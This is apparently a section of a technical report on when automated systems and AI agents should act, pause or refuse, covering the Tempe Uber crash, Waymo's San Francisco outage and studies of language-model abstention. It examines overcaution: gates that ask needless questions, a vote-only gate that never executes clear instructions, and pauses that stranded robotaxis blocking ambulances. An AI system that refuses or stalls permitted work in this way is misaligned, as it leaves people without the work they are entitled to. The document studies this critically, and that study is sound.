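Pooling evidence lets reassuring findings offset a mild warning, and lets several mild warnings justify a refusal. As in Wald's test, each finding has to add new evidence. If all four warnings come from the same stale link, they amount to one warning, and a gate that counts them as four refuses an instruction it should have paused. Correlation between checks reduces the number of pauses when each check reaches its own state before the states are combined, but it makes a pooled estimate overconfident unless the designer allows for the overlap. An attacker can also cancel a warning in a pooled estimate by planting reassuring evidence.

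A gate can pool the access log, the file dates and the owner's reply into one probability that the folder is unused. Separate requirements, such as a department head's approval, stay outside the pool. The gate can then apply most-restrictive-wins to the pooled result, the audit check and the approval check. If pooling reduces ten independent checks to four, each still pausing 2 per cent of actions, the share of actions paused falls from about 18 per cent to about 8 per cent.

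## Is pausing a safe default when time is passing?

Pausing a deletion leaves the folder where it is, and an hour's delay usually does little harm. Pausing is not neutral for a moving machine. A car at 45 miles an hour covers about 20 metres in a second, so if its software delays an action by a second, the car is about 20 metres closer to whatever lies ahead when the action begins.

In *The Will to Believe*, the American philosopher William James calls an option "forced" when there is no way to avoid choosing. A person deciding whether to go out with or without an umbrella can avoid the choice by staying at home. But the choice between accepting a truth and going without it is forced, because anyone who postpones the decision goes without the truth in the meantime. In James's example, a man who hesitates indefinitely to propose to a woman because he isn't sure she would prove an angel loses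 her as surely as if he had married someone else.

James was defending religious belief that runs ahead of the evidence, and the design of a gate doesn't depend on whether he was right. He also thought that scientists can nearly always wait, because the facts of nature don't change in the meantime. His useful point for machines is that, when an option is forced, pausing has the same effect as giving one of the answers. Which answer that is depends on what the machine does if no new command arrives. Withholding a delete command has the same immediate effect as refusing it, and withholding a brake command has the same effect as deciding not to brake. In Tempe, Arizona, a car kept moving towards a pedestrian during a pause, and in San Francisco, pauses left cars standing at road junctions.

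### One second in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo with an experimental driving system made by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road. An operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the crash from the car's data.

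Uber was concerned that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so it programmed a one-second delay called "action suppression". The delay began when preventing a collision would take harder or more sudden braking than the software's limits allowed. During that second, the software held back the brakes while it checked the hazard and calculated another path, or until the operator took over, but it didn't alert the operator.

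If the hazard was still there after that second, the software braked as hard as its limits allowed, but only if this would prevent the collision. If it wouldn't, the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. Uber hadn't designed it to brake hard just to make an impact less severe.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What the driving system did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Detected the woman by radar and classified her as a vehicle |
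| 5.2 to 2.7 | About 45 | Switched several times between "other" and "vehicle" |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Classified her as a bicycle outside the car's path |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Classified her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Classified her as a bicycle in the car's path, found it too late to steer around her and began action suppression |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Ended action suppression, sounded an alert and initiated a gradual slowdown |
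| 0.02 | 39.0 | Disengaged as the operator took the steering wheel |

The car was slowing before the alert only because it was approaching a planned right turn. Whenever the software reclassified the woman, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing. More than four seconds passed this way before the pause began.

Removing the pause alone would probably not have saved her. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when action suppression started. By a rough calculation, braking at once within Uber's limits would have cut the impact speed only from 39 to about 35 mph, because one limit restricted how quickly braking could build up. Uber quadrupled that limit after the crash. With the new limit and the same maximum braking, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph.

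The NTSB attributed the crash mainly to the operator, whose phone had distracted her from monitoring the road. It named Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of operators among the contributing factors. It also found that ruling out emergency braking when a crash was unavoidable had increased the risk of testing on public roads, though it didn't list action suppression as a cause.

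The operator looked down for about five seconds and looked up about one second before impact, roughly when the software started to wait. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. Even so, Uber's design relied on her to resolve an emergency but had no alert to warn her of it. Uber later shortened the delay, then removed it, and reported no increase in false alarms. But by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, so this is weak evidence about how often the car would have braked needlessly at 45 mph.

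### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross. Sometimes a car also asks a remote agent to confirm that it should go. According to testimony in NDTV's *Waymo Reveals Its Driverless Cars Are "Guided" By Remote Workers In Philippines*, the agents don't steer or brake, and the car can reject their advice.

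Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. In a later filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) explains that a car that requests a check waits until an agent answers, usually promptly. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above normal, answers slowed, and some cars stayed at the junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

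Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point, and they made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. The total overstates the effect of the confirmation checks because it also includes stops caused by traffic and other drivers. After more than 96 per cent of the stops, the car drove on by itself.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) identifies 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six the previous Saturday. A stationary Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency workers 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. The agency acknowledges that it is hard to separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut.

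Accounts of the cause differ. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* attributes the stops to a mobile network failure that left the cars unable to contact Waymo. In its filing, Waymo blames a surge in requests. Both may have contributed, and a car that waits for an answer would stop in either case.

Two state regulators said they were looking into the outage, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). California has since introduced new rules that require companies to answer calls from emergency workers within 30 seconds and direct their cars out of a closed area within two minutes of an official order, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the power to close an area comes from a 2024 law,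 so it was not a response to the outage. The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations*. Three days later, Waymo cars were again part of gridlock during San Francisco's Fourth of July celebrations, and ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that the mayor asked for statewide standards.

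Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when its fleet was small. A few seconds' wait for confirmation is easy to justify for one car at a dark traffic signal. But a loss matrix that includes only the passenger's and agent's time omits the delay to an ambulance behind the car.

### When stopping isn't safe

A stop is safe only if the machine can stay where it is until the answer comes. A car shouldn't stop on a railway crossing or in a fast lane. An aircraft can't stop in flight, and a robot arm holding a heavy load over somebody shouldn't cut power to its motors. Pausing software can also be unsafe. A program that pauses halfway through a transfer may have taken money from one account without paying it into the other, so it needs to finish or undo the transfer before it waits.

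Designers of driverless cars therefore plan for a "minimal risk condition". Arizona's 2018 executive order, which the NTSB quotes, describes this as a low-risk mode in which a car without a human driver reaches "a reasonably safe state, such as bringing the vehicle to a complete stop". Stopping is only an example. It might be reasonably safe to stop in the lane on a quiet street, but a car in a junction with an ambulance behind it would need to clear the junction and pull over. Waymo eventually directed its fleet to do this on the night of the power cut.

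The definition also applies only after the driving system has failed. A car waiting for an agent to confirm that it can cross hasn't failed in that sense, so a designer could provide a good minimal risk condition and still leave the car at the junction indefinitely. One remedy is to treat an unanswered question as a failure after a set time.

Asking earlier can also reduce the delay. A car travelling at 20 metres a second needs about 67 metres to stop if it brakes gently, at 3 metres per second squared. If the car asks an agent about a dark signal from 200 metres away, the agent has nearly seven seconds to answer before the car must start braking. A reply within that time causes no delay. If the car asks only once it reaches the stop line, it has to wait there until the answer arrives.

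Engineers can also provide a second, simpler controller. In the Simplex architecture, developed by Lui Sha and colleagues in the 1990s, a complex controller normally runs the machine. A monitor switches to the simple controller if the next command would put the machine in a state from which the simple controller couldn't keep it safe. The switch has to happen early enough for that controller to work, so it can't wait until the hazard is certain.

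The car in Tempe had a similar system, made by Volvo, that could warn a driver and brake for pedestrians. Uber's software deactivated it because its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements with its system on. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequencies, worked with Volvo to set priorities between braking commands and left Volvo's system on.

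### Alerts in stages

Volvo's system also shows how to involve a person without waiting for one. In the simulation, it warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact. The driver had just over a second to respond, and without a response the system braked by itself 1.4 seconds before impact. Uber's software first held back the brakes, then sounded its alert 0.2 seconds before impact, when the operator could do almost nothing.

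Uber handled a less urgent handover better. When the car was about to leave the area Uber had mapped, it sounded an alert. If the operator didn't take control, it sounded another and began to slow down. The system had time to do this because the boundary's location was known well in advance.

Airliners use staged alerts with more time between them. Their collision-avoidance system, TCAS, exchanges signals with nearby aircraft and estimates how soon they will be closest. It first issues a traffic advisory, typically 20 to 48 seconds before that point, depending on altitude. This shows the pilots where the other aircraft is so they can look for it and prepare. If the danger continues, a resolution advisory follows with about 15 to 35 seconds left, instructing them to climb or descend, for example. Pilots should normally start to respond within five seconds. When both aircraft have TCAS, the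 systems coordinate so that one climbs while the other descends.

A traffic advisory resembles a pause because it prompts pilots to gather information, but it doesn't stop the flight or delay a later instruction. A resolution advisory leaves pilots little room to seek a second opinion. In 2002, over Überlingen, Germany, a passenger jet's crew followed an air traffic controller's order to descend when their system had told them to climb. The other aircraft was also descending, as its own system had instructed, and the collision killed all 71 people on both aircraft. Under international procedures, pilots are now supposed to follow the resolution advisory even if a controller disagrees.

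Staged alerts depend on early detection. With 1.2 seconds left before impact, Uber's software had no time for a useful exchange with the operator. If the sensors had correctly detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, a warning could have given the operator a realistic chance to act.

### When nobody answers

The losses used to set a gate's thresholds should include the loss from waiting. For Derner's robot, at a 0.9 probability that an instruction is clear, the expected loss from pausing was 0.9 units lower than that from proceeding. If each minute of waiting adds one unit, whether the instruction is clear or unsafe, pausing is better than proceeding at that probability only when the expected wait is less than 54 seconds. When the expected wait is longer than about two minutes and ten seconds, pausing is not the best choice at any probability.

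A gate that assigns a fixed penalty to pausing will keep sending questions to reviewers even when the queue is already an hour long. The penalty can instead rise as the queue grows, but the gate will then carry out more doubtful actions when reviewers are busy, which an attacker could exploit by flooding the queue. A designer may prefer to stop accepting new work when the queue gets too long, as Waymo did when it suspended rides.

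Every pause needs a time limit. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance for building AI agents on Amazon's cloud, warns that an agent can otherwise stall indefinitely when reviewers are unavailable. It suggests passing the request to a second reviewer or a manager, or using a safe fallback, typically blocking the operation. These steps must be finished before waiting becomes unsafe. For example, if an action becomes dangerous to postpone after 15 minutes, the first and second reviewers can't have ten minutes each.

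When time runs out, the gate must proceed or refuse, usually with no better information than before. Based on expected loss alone, Derner's robot would proceed if the probability of a clear instruction was above 5/6, just as it would after a vague reply. But a gate waiting for a department head's approval should refuse, because her silence doesn't count as approval.

When a pause expires without an answer, the system should usually refuse irreversible actions too. If unanswered payments went through, a thief could submit one at three in the morning or bury it under hundreds of other requests. Refusing by default also gives the person who wants the payment a reason to find a reviewer.

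When a pause on a protective action expires, the system should usually proceed. Suppose a gate pauses before closing a gas valve because two sensors disagree, and nobody answers. Closing the valve may interrupt production, but leaving it open could cause an explosion. Emergency braking is similar, although braking hard for a false alarm can cause a rear-end crash. A rule that always blocks the proposed action on expiry would be safe for the payment but dangerous for the valve. The designer has to decide which outcome is safer for each kind of action, and sometimes for each situation.

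### How many reviewers does a fleet need?

The wait depends on how many people are available to answer. Suppose a company runs 1,000 machines, each machine pauses once an hour, and each pause takes a reviewer two minutes. That makes 2,000 minutes of work an hour, which would fully occupy about 33 reviewers. If each machine paused six times an hour, the company would need 200 reviewers.

Full occupation is a poor target because requests don't arrive evenly. If they arrive at random and the time needed to answer them varies, a standard queueing formula gives these average waits before a reviewer starts on a request:

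| Reviewers | Share of time each is busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 33 | 100% | Grows without limit |
| 34 | 98% | 2.6 minutes |
| 36 | 93% | 25 seconds |
| 40 | 83% | 3 seconds |

A company that employs 34 reviewers and wants shorter waits gains a great deal from hiring six more. A manager who sees that 40 reviewers are idle for a sixth of their time may be tempted to cut the team, but that idle time is why the machines hardly wait. (How well people judge when they answer a question every two minutes is another matter.)

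The formula assumes that the machines pause independently, but a power cut, a software fault or heavy snow can make them all pause more often at once. Suppose the rate rises to six pauses for each hour a machine is running, while the company has 40 reviewers. Together they can answer 1,200 questions an hour, enough to keep only 200 machines running. The other 800 would be paused, and each pause would last about 40 minutes. About half the fleet would be paused within ten minutes of the surge starting. The 40 reviewers, who are enough for an ordinary day, would be only a fifth of the number needed to keep the whole fleet running.

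CBS News reports that Waymo has about 70 people available at any time to help its cars, and Cyprus Mail puts the fleet at more than 2,500 vehicles. If half of the 829 cars in the affected area had requested help at once, and each request took an assumed two minutes to answer, the 70 agents would have needed about 12 minutes to answer them all, even with no requests from elsewhere.

The order in which agents answer requests also matters. Stanford CIS, a centre that studies technology and law, points out that some of the stationary robotaxis were blocking others. An agent who answers the oldest request first may release a car that still can't move, so the software needs to identify the car causing the jam. It also needs to put requests from cars blocking an ambulance first.

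Companies can hire more reviewers or keep some on call, but when many questions share a cause, reducing their number may be more effective. Waymo has added an internal alert for a sudden rise in questions about dark signals. It can also mark a region as having no power, so that the cars there need to send fewer questions. One person can then answer in advance a question that hundreds of cars would have sent separately. A mistake in marking the region would also affect hundreds of cars, so that decision deserves more careful checking than a reply to one car.

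## Do three-way and abstaining systems make fewer costly errors in tests?

Paying for reviewers and designing fallbacks is worthwhile only if the gate pauses on cases that would otherwise go wrong. Researchers have tested this with robot instructions, pairs of sentences, exam questions and medical images. The results are mostly encouraging, but few tests compare a three-state system with a good two-state one.

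### Derner's robot gate

Derner tested his gate, CATWAY, on written decisions, without running a robot. Each test item describes a scene, including the robot's skills, the objects in view and the safety rules, and gives an instruction. For example, "Put a bolt in tray 1" is ambiguous if the workstation stocks three types of bolt. Derner tested three small language models (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemma 4 31B), each with and without a short reasoning step, for a total of six configurations. He scored every decision with the same loss matrix he had used to derive the thresholds, so an average loss of 1 is as bad as asking one needless question per instruction.

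CATWAY queries the model eleven times about each instruction. Ten queries each produce a vote on the instruction's condition, and one produces ratings from 0 to 1 for its ambiguity, infeasibility and risk. A logistic regression, a simple statistical model, converts the votes and ratings into probabilities for the four conditions. Derner fitted the regression to 432 household instructions with known answers. He then tested it, without further changes, on 441 other household instructions, 181 instructions for two new robots (a factory arm and an indoor delivery robot), and 198 from TRUST-NAV, a smart-home benchmark by other researchers.

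The table gives the average loss over the six configurations. The last column counts unsafe instructions executed in the first decision, out of 852 (142 instructions in each configuration).

| Method | Queries per decision | Household | New robots | TRUST-NAV | Unsafe executed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CATWAY | 11 | 0.277 | 0.052 | 0.120 | 0 |
| Conformal set rule | 10 | 0.399 | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0 |
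| Single probability threshold | 10 | 0.367 | 0.077 | 0.117 | 0 |
| Prompt that states the losses | 1 | 0.573 | 0.173 | 0.187 | 4 |
| Unguarded agent | 1 | 0.816 | 0.364 | 0.292 | 3 |
| Direct prompt | 1 | 0.827 | 0.308 | 0.402 | 1 |

The direct prompt asks the model to reply with one word, either "execute", "ask" or "refuse". The unguarded agent writes a plan for the robot, and the plan's first step counts as its decision. The household tests compared CATWAY with these two methods and with the prompt that states the losses, each in six configurations. CATWAY's loss was significantly lower in all 18 household comparisons, in 9 of 18 with the new robots and in 10 of 18 on TRUST-NAV. It was never significantly higher.

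Unsafe executions explain very little of this advantage. The direct prompt executed only one unsafe instruction in 852 decisions. Even if that was a household instruction, it added less than 0.01 to the prompt's average loss, which was 0.55 higher than CATWAY's. Derner reports that the direct prompt and the agent do worst on ambiguous, infeasible and unsafe instructions. Since they almost never executed unsafe instructions, much of their loss probably came from guessing what an ambiguous instruction meant or attempting something the robot couldn't do.

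CATWAY's record of no unsafe executions does not show that it is safer. A gate that executes 2 per cent of unsafe instructions would still have about a 6 per cent chance of executing none of the 142 in one configuration. The prompt that states the losses led to four unsafe executions, but that difference could also be due to chance.

CATWAY was more cautious than the direct prompt with the 183 clear household instructions, executing 72 per cent of them at once, compared with 92 per cent. It therefore delayed or refused about 51, and the direct prompt about 15. Each of those 51 added at least one unit of loss, and together they account for at least two fifths of CATWAY's remaining household loss. CATWAY does less well if questions are more of a nuisance than Derner assumed. When Derner doubled the loss from a needless question about a clear instruction, and also raised the loss from questions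 about infeasible and unsafe ones, CATWAY's household loss rose from 0.28 to 0.43.

All the methods in the table could ask a question, so the study compares ways of choosing among three actions rather than three actions with two. The loss matrix still implies a minimum loss for a binary gate, because refusing an ambiguous instruction loses 3 and executing it loses 5. With 87 ambiguous instructions among the 441 household ones, a binary gate that always made the better choice would lose an average of at least 0.59 per instruction. But this minimum follows from the test's design, since Derner defined ambiguous instructions as ones the robot should ask about and assigned no loss to asking about them.

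The simpler gates in the table, a conformal set rule like KnowNo's and a single threshold like Chow's, used the same 432 labelled instructions as CATWAY. Neither differed significantly from CATWAY outside the household domain, and within it CATWAY's advantage was significant only for Haiku and Gemma without reasoning. Much of CATWAY's advantage over the prompts may therefore come from labelled examples and more queries. Derner didn't test whether asking the direct prompt eleven times and combining its answers would close the gap.

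The study's single author compared 120 variants of the gate and chose among them with a fixed rule that used only the calibration data. However, he defined the variants and the rule after seeing test results, which may have influenced what he tried. He wrote many of the items with help from Claude Opus 5.5, a relative of one of the tested models, and was the only person to check the labels. Scripts simulated the people answering the robot's questions. But he published the code and all the model answers he collected, so other researchers can repeat the analysis.

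### Why ten identical votes stopped a gate from acting

Before scoring the test answers, Derner specified a comparison that used a simpler gate based only on the ten votes. With the new robots, this gate did worse than the direct prompt for Gemma without reasoning, because it triggered a question about every clear instruction.

This gate adds a small number of imaginary votes, ν (nu), to each of the four conditions, so even ten out of ten votes for "clear" leave some probability for the other three. The probability of "clear" is then (10 + ν) ÷ (10 + 4ν), and that of each other condition is ν ÷ (10 + 4ν). Derner fitted ν to the household data, so a model whose unanimous votes were often wrong got a larger ν.

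Derner's losses for executing an ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe instruction (5, 3 and 20) add up to 28, so the expected loss from executing is 28ν ÷ (10 + 4ν). With his losses for asking, the expected loss from a question is exactly 1 for any ν. The gate therefore executes only if 28ν is less than 10 + 4ν, which means ν is below 5/12 (about 0.417).

| Model, without reasoning | Fitted ν | Probability of "clear" after ten votes for it | Expected loss from executing | Decision |
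|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.398 | 0.897 | 0.96 | Execute |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.447 | 0.886 | 1.06 | Ask |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.562 | 0.862 | 1.28 | Ask |

If this gate asks even after all ten votes are for "clear", the strongest evidence it can receive, it also asks after any weaker vote and so never executes a clear instruction. Luna usually executed clear instructions and Gemma executed none because their estimated probabilities differed by about one percentage point.

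The caution was reasonable in the household tests, where 38 of Gemma's 199 unanimous votes for "clear" were wrong. With the new robots, all 42 such votes were right, and the gate asked 42 unnecessary questions. Its average loss there was 0.271, compared with 0.094 for the direct prompt. On TRUST-NAV its loss was 0.490, compared with 0.182 for the unguarded agent using the same model. Chance played a large part in these results, since when Derner repeatedly resampled the household data and refitted ν, Gemma's value was above the limit about half the time. A value one step lower on his grid would have cut the loss with the new robots to 0.039.

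CATWAY avoids the problem because its ratings of ambiguity, infeasibility and risk can differ between two instructions that both get ten votes for "clear". With the new robots, it executed 89 to 100 per cent of instructions with unanimous "clear" votes, depending on the configuration. A short reasoning step also helped by making Gemma's votes more accurate. This lowered the fitted ν to 0.112, and the vote-only gate then executed every instruction with a unanimous "clear" vote.

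### Telling a language model what mistakes cost

A much simpler approach is to state the losses in the prompt and let the model choose. Researchers have tested this several times since 2025, mostly with exam questions that a model can answer or decline. Declining requires weighing doubt against loss, as pausing does, but nobody follows up on a declined question.

Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, gave six models multiple-choice questions under different scoring rules. Under one rule, a right answer earned nothing, a wrong one lost a point and declining scored zero, so a model had no reason to answer anything. On graduate-level science questions, the models declined only 6 to 42 per cent of the time. They declined 93 to 99 per cent of the time when offered a plain gamble with the same payoffs, which suggests they could handle the arithmetic well on its own.

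The models seemed to have trouble answering a question, judging their confidence and weighing the payoffs at once, so Wu and colleagues split these steps into separate prompts. This raised the average score on the science questions from −3.47 to −1.31 when a right answer earned one point and a wrong one lost eight. That is a large improvement, but still worse than the zero a model would have scored by declining every question. When the penalty for wrong answers was small, the separate prompts lowered scores slightly.

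Newer models did no better with heavier penalties. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave one point for a right answer and varied the penalty for a wrong one from 0.1 to 100 points. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99 per cent confident. The tested models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, answered almost every question at every penalty, even very hard ones on which they reported much lower confidence.

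Wang and colleagues then ignored the models' decisions and used separate code to apply the correct threshold to their stated confidence. For penalties of 10 and above, this raised GPT-5-mini's score on the hardest questions from −0.54 to −0.09, on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. All ten models improved, but they all still scored below zero, which is worse than never answering. Moving the decision into code corrects a model's failure to use its own confidence, but the model is still overconfident.

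A model that reasons before deciding may use stated losses better. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) had models predict recorded human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan, and then either act on the prediction or escalate the case to a person. The prompt gave a simple rule's accuracy on similar cases. If a wrong action is four times as bad as an escalation, the model should escalate whenever that accuracy is below 75 per cent. The table shows how often two models made the right choice.

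| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Losses not stated | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Losses stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning, losses not stated | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| More reasoning, losses stated | 78.8% | 87.1% |

The rows without stated losses are a weak baseline, since the models could not work out the 75 per cent threshold without them. The gain from combining reasoning with stated losses is still clear. But even at its best, GPT-5-mini got about one decision in eight wrong, although it was given the accuracy and the losses and only had to compare them.

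Models also differ in how readily they escalate when they aren't told the losses. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju estimated the accuracy at which each model escalated half the time. This threshold was about 53 per cent for GPT-5-mini and 92 per cent for Llama 4 Maverick, and a model's size didn't predict it. Replacing one model with another could therefore change how often a company's agent pauses, even if the company's own code stays the same.

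How often a model abstains can depend more on the prompt's wording than on the threshold it sets. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of small open models on short factual questions. Each prompt told the model to abstain if its chance of being right was below a stated threshold. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20 to 91 per cent. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50 to 90 per cent lowered the rate by less than one percentage point, when it should have increased it.

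Moon also gave the models the probability that a suggested answer was right, so they only had to compare it with the threshold. They scored 0.037 on a scale where 1 means their decisions follow the rule exactly and 0 means the threshold has no effect. If a model pauses more often after a developer adds a warning about serious mistakes, that doesn't show that it is using the losses to decide. A better check is to change only the stated loss and see whether the decisions change in the cases where they should.

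Some results are more favourable. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), a larger Qwen model abstained more often as the instructed threshold rose. At 80 per cent confidence, it was equally likely to answer or abstain when the threshold was about 67 per cent, so it was more cautious than instructed. In Derner's tests, stating the losses in the prompt cut the average loss in the household domain from 0.83 to 0.57. Outside that domain, this prompt didn't differ significantly from CATWAY in four of the six configurations, including all three with reasoning. Derner used moderate losses, which may be easier for a model to follow than a penalty of 100.

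Training can have a stronger effect than a prompt. In *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), models trained with different penalties for errors developed different patterns of abstention. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B to write out the expected loss before deciding, and its choices became almost perfect, even on a type of decision it had not been trained on. The model still needed a good probability from elsewhere. When they removed the stated accuracy from the prompt, it made up a figure, and the share of right choices fell to about 84 per cent.

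### Learning the pause as a class

An engineer can also train a model to output the pause directly. *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (Chandrasekaran, 2026) describes EvaluatorDPT, which chooses between YES, NO and TBD and learns all three from labelled examples. Hendrickx and colleagues call this design an integrated rejector. Training the parts that answer and abstain together can improve both, but makes it hard to tell whether a particular pause came from doubt about the answer or from the part that learned to abstain.

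The examples come mainly from public collections of sentence pairs. If the first sentence supports the second, the label is YES; if it contradicts it, NO; and if it settles nothing, TBD. "The manager approved one new project this quarter", for instance, doesn't establish that the manager approved all of them. On 44,597 test pairs, the model chose the right label 82.6 per cent of the time. Its macro F1 was 0.825. (F1 combines how many of a class's cases a model finds with how many of its claims about that class are right, and macro F1 is the average over the classes.)

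TBD was the hardest class. Of the 14,064 pairs that should have been TBD, the model labelled 1,729 YES and 1,143 NO, about 20 per cent in total. For a gate, wrong YES labels matter most. The model labelled 15,282 pairs YES, but about 11 per cent of these should have been pauses and another 7 per cent refusals, so nearly one action in five would have been wrong. About a fifth of its pauses were unnecessary.

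Chandrasekaran compares the model with a binary version that has to answer YES or NO, which scored a macro F1 of only 0.49. The binary version never answers TBD, so its F1 for that class is zero, and it wrongly labels every TBD pair YES or NO. Even if it labelled every true YES and NO correctly, its macro F1 on this test would be at most about 0.56. The comparison therefore shows only that the binary version can't answer TBD, which was already clear from its design.

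A useful test would compare EvaluatorDPT with a separately trained binary model that abstains when it is unsure, with the binary model's threshold set so that it abstains as often as EvaluatorDPT returns TBD, in about 32 per cent of cases. The better system would take fewer wrong actions in the remaining cases. Chandrasekaran tested confidence thresholds, but applied them to EvaluatorDPT's own three-way output and measured the result on the 90 per cent of cases that passed. He acknowledges that separately trained abstaining models are missing from the comparison.

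EvaluatorDPT might well do better in that comparison. A model can learn to recognise, with high confidence, that a pair of sentences doesn't settle the question. A binary model might be equally confident in a wrong YES because the two sentences share so many words. But TBD covers the kinds of insufficient evidence in the training data, so the model may not output it for a new kind of request. Chandrasekaran didn't test the model on another domain.

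Learned pauses can also produce misleading scores. In learning to defer, a model learns from both the right answers and a human expert's answers, and hands a case to the expert when the expert is more likely than the model to be right. Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, examined a leading version by Mozannar and Sontag. If its score for deferring is s, the implied probability that the expert is right is s ÷ (1 − s), which exceeds 1 whenever s is above one half. This happened for 39 per cent of the images in one test.

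The system could still decide sensibly when to defer to the expert, but nobody could use the score to estimate the remaining risk. Verma and Nalisnick fixed this without losing accuracy by training a separate yes-or-no classifier for the expert and for each class.

### Screening for disease

Medicine has some of the largest tests of systems that leave cases undecided. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk et al., 2025) reports the PRAIM study, which covered about 463,000 women at 12 German screening sites. Two radiologists read each woman's scans. The AI marked scans that looked very likely to be normal, flagged those that looked highly suspicious and left the rest unmarked. If a radiologist judged a flagged scan unsuspicious, the software displayed an alert prompting the radiologist to look again.

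Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when at least one of them used the AI, compared with 5.7 when neither did. With the AI, they called back slightly fewer women for further tests (37.4 per 1,000 compared with 38.3), so the extra cancers didn't come from calling back more women. Alerts that radiologists accepted led to 204 cancer diagnoses, although the second radiologist might have found some of those anyway. Twenty women whose scans the AI had marked as normal were diagnosed with cancer because radiologists had sent them for further assessment.

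Those 20 cases show why the result doesn't transfer directly to a gate that acts alone. The AI's "normal" mark was advice, and radiologists still read the scan. The study wasn't randomised. Radiologists chose when to use the AI, so Eisemann and colleagues had to correct statistically for differences between the groups. PRAIM also didn't test whether the unmarked middle category was useful. An AI that only raised alerts might have found just as many cancers, while the "normal" mark mainly offered a way to save time.

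An older trial shows how much results depend on the way researchers count undecided cases. IDx-DR examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes, without a doctor interpreting the images. In 2018 it became the first autonomous diagnostic AI that the US Food and Drug Administration authorised. It can report disease, no disease or insufficient image quality. In the last case, staff retake the photographs, using eye drops to widen the pupils if necessary, and refer the patient to a specialist if that fails.

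Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) tested IDx-DR in primary care clinics. It gave a result for 819 (96 per cent) of the 852 participants whom human graders could assess. The researchers reported that share separately and calculated accuracy only from the 819. IDx-DR detected 173 of the 198 people with disease (87 per cent) and cleared 556 of the 621 without it (90 per cent).

Including the other 33 people could change those figures. If all of them had the disease and the trial had counted each as a miss, the detection rate would have been 75 per cent. That would be too harsh if they all went on to see a specialist, but leaving them out is too generous if some never did. The trial reported both accuracy and coverage, so readers can make their own calculation.

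### People and places that the calibration data missed

Abstaining can lower the average error rate while raising it for some groups. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2021), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, had models abstain on their least confident cases in five image and text datasets. Average accuracy improved as the models abstained more, but the gaps between groups often widened, and accuracy fell for some groups.

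This happens when a model gives wrong answers with high confidence for a group. For example, a model that has learned to recognise water birds partly from the water behind them may confidently misidentify one photographed on land. In the invented figures below, the model abstains whenever its confidence is low.

| | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Unsure and right | Unsure and wrong | Accuracy without abstaining | Accuracy when abstaining |
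|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority (900 cases) | 780 | 20 | 60 | 40 | 93% | 98% |
| Minority (100 cases) | 15 | 35 | 25 | 25 | 40% | 30% |
| All (1,000 cases) | 795 | 55 | 85 | 65 | 88% | 94% |

For the minority, abstention removed the half of the cases where the model did better and kept the half where it did worse. A team that looked only at the bottom row would still think abstention was working. Jones and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of bell-shaped confidence distributions, abstaining raises a group's accuracy if the model gets more than half of that group's cases right and lowers it if the model gets fewer than half right. When they trained models to be about equally accurate for every group before abstention, abstaining helped every group. That training requires group labels for each example, which an organisation may not have.

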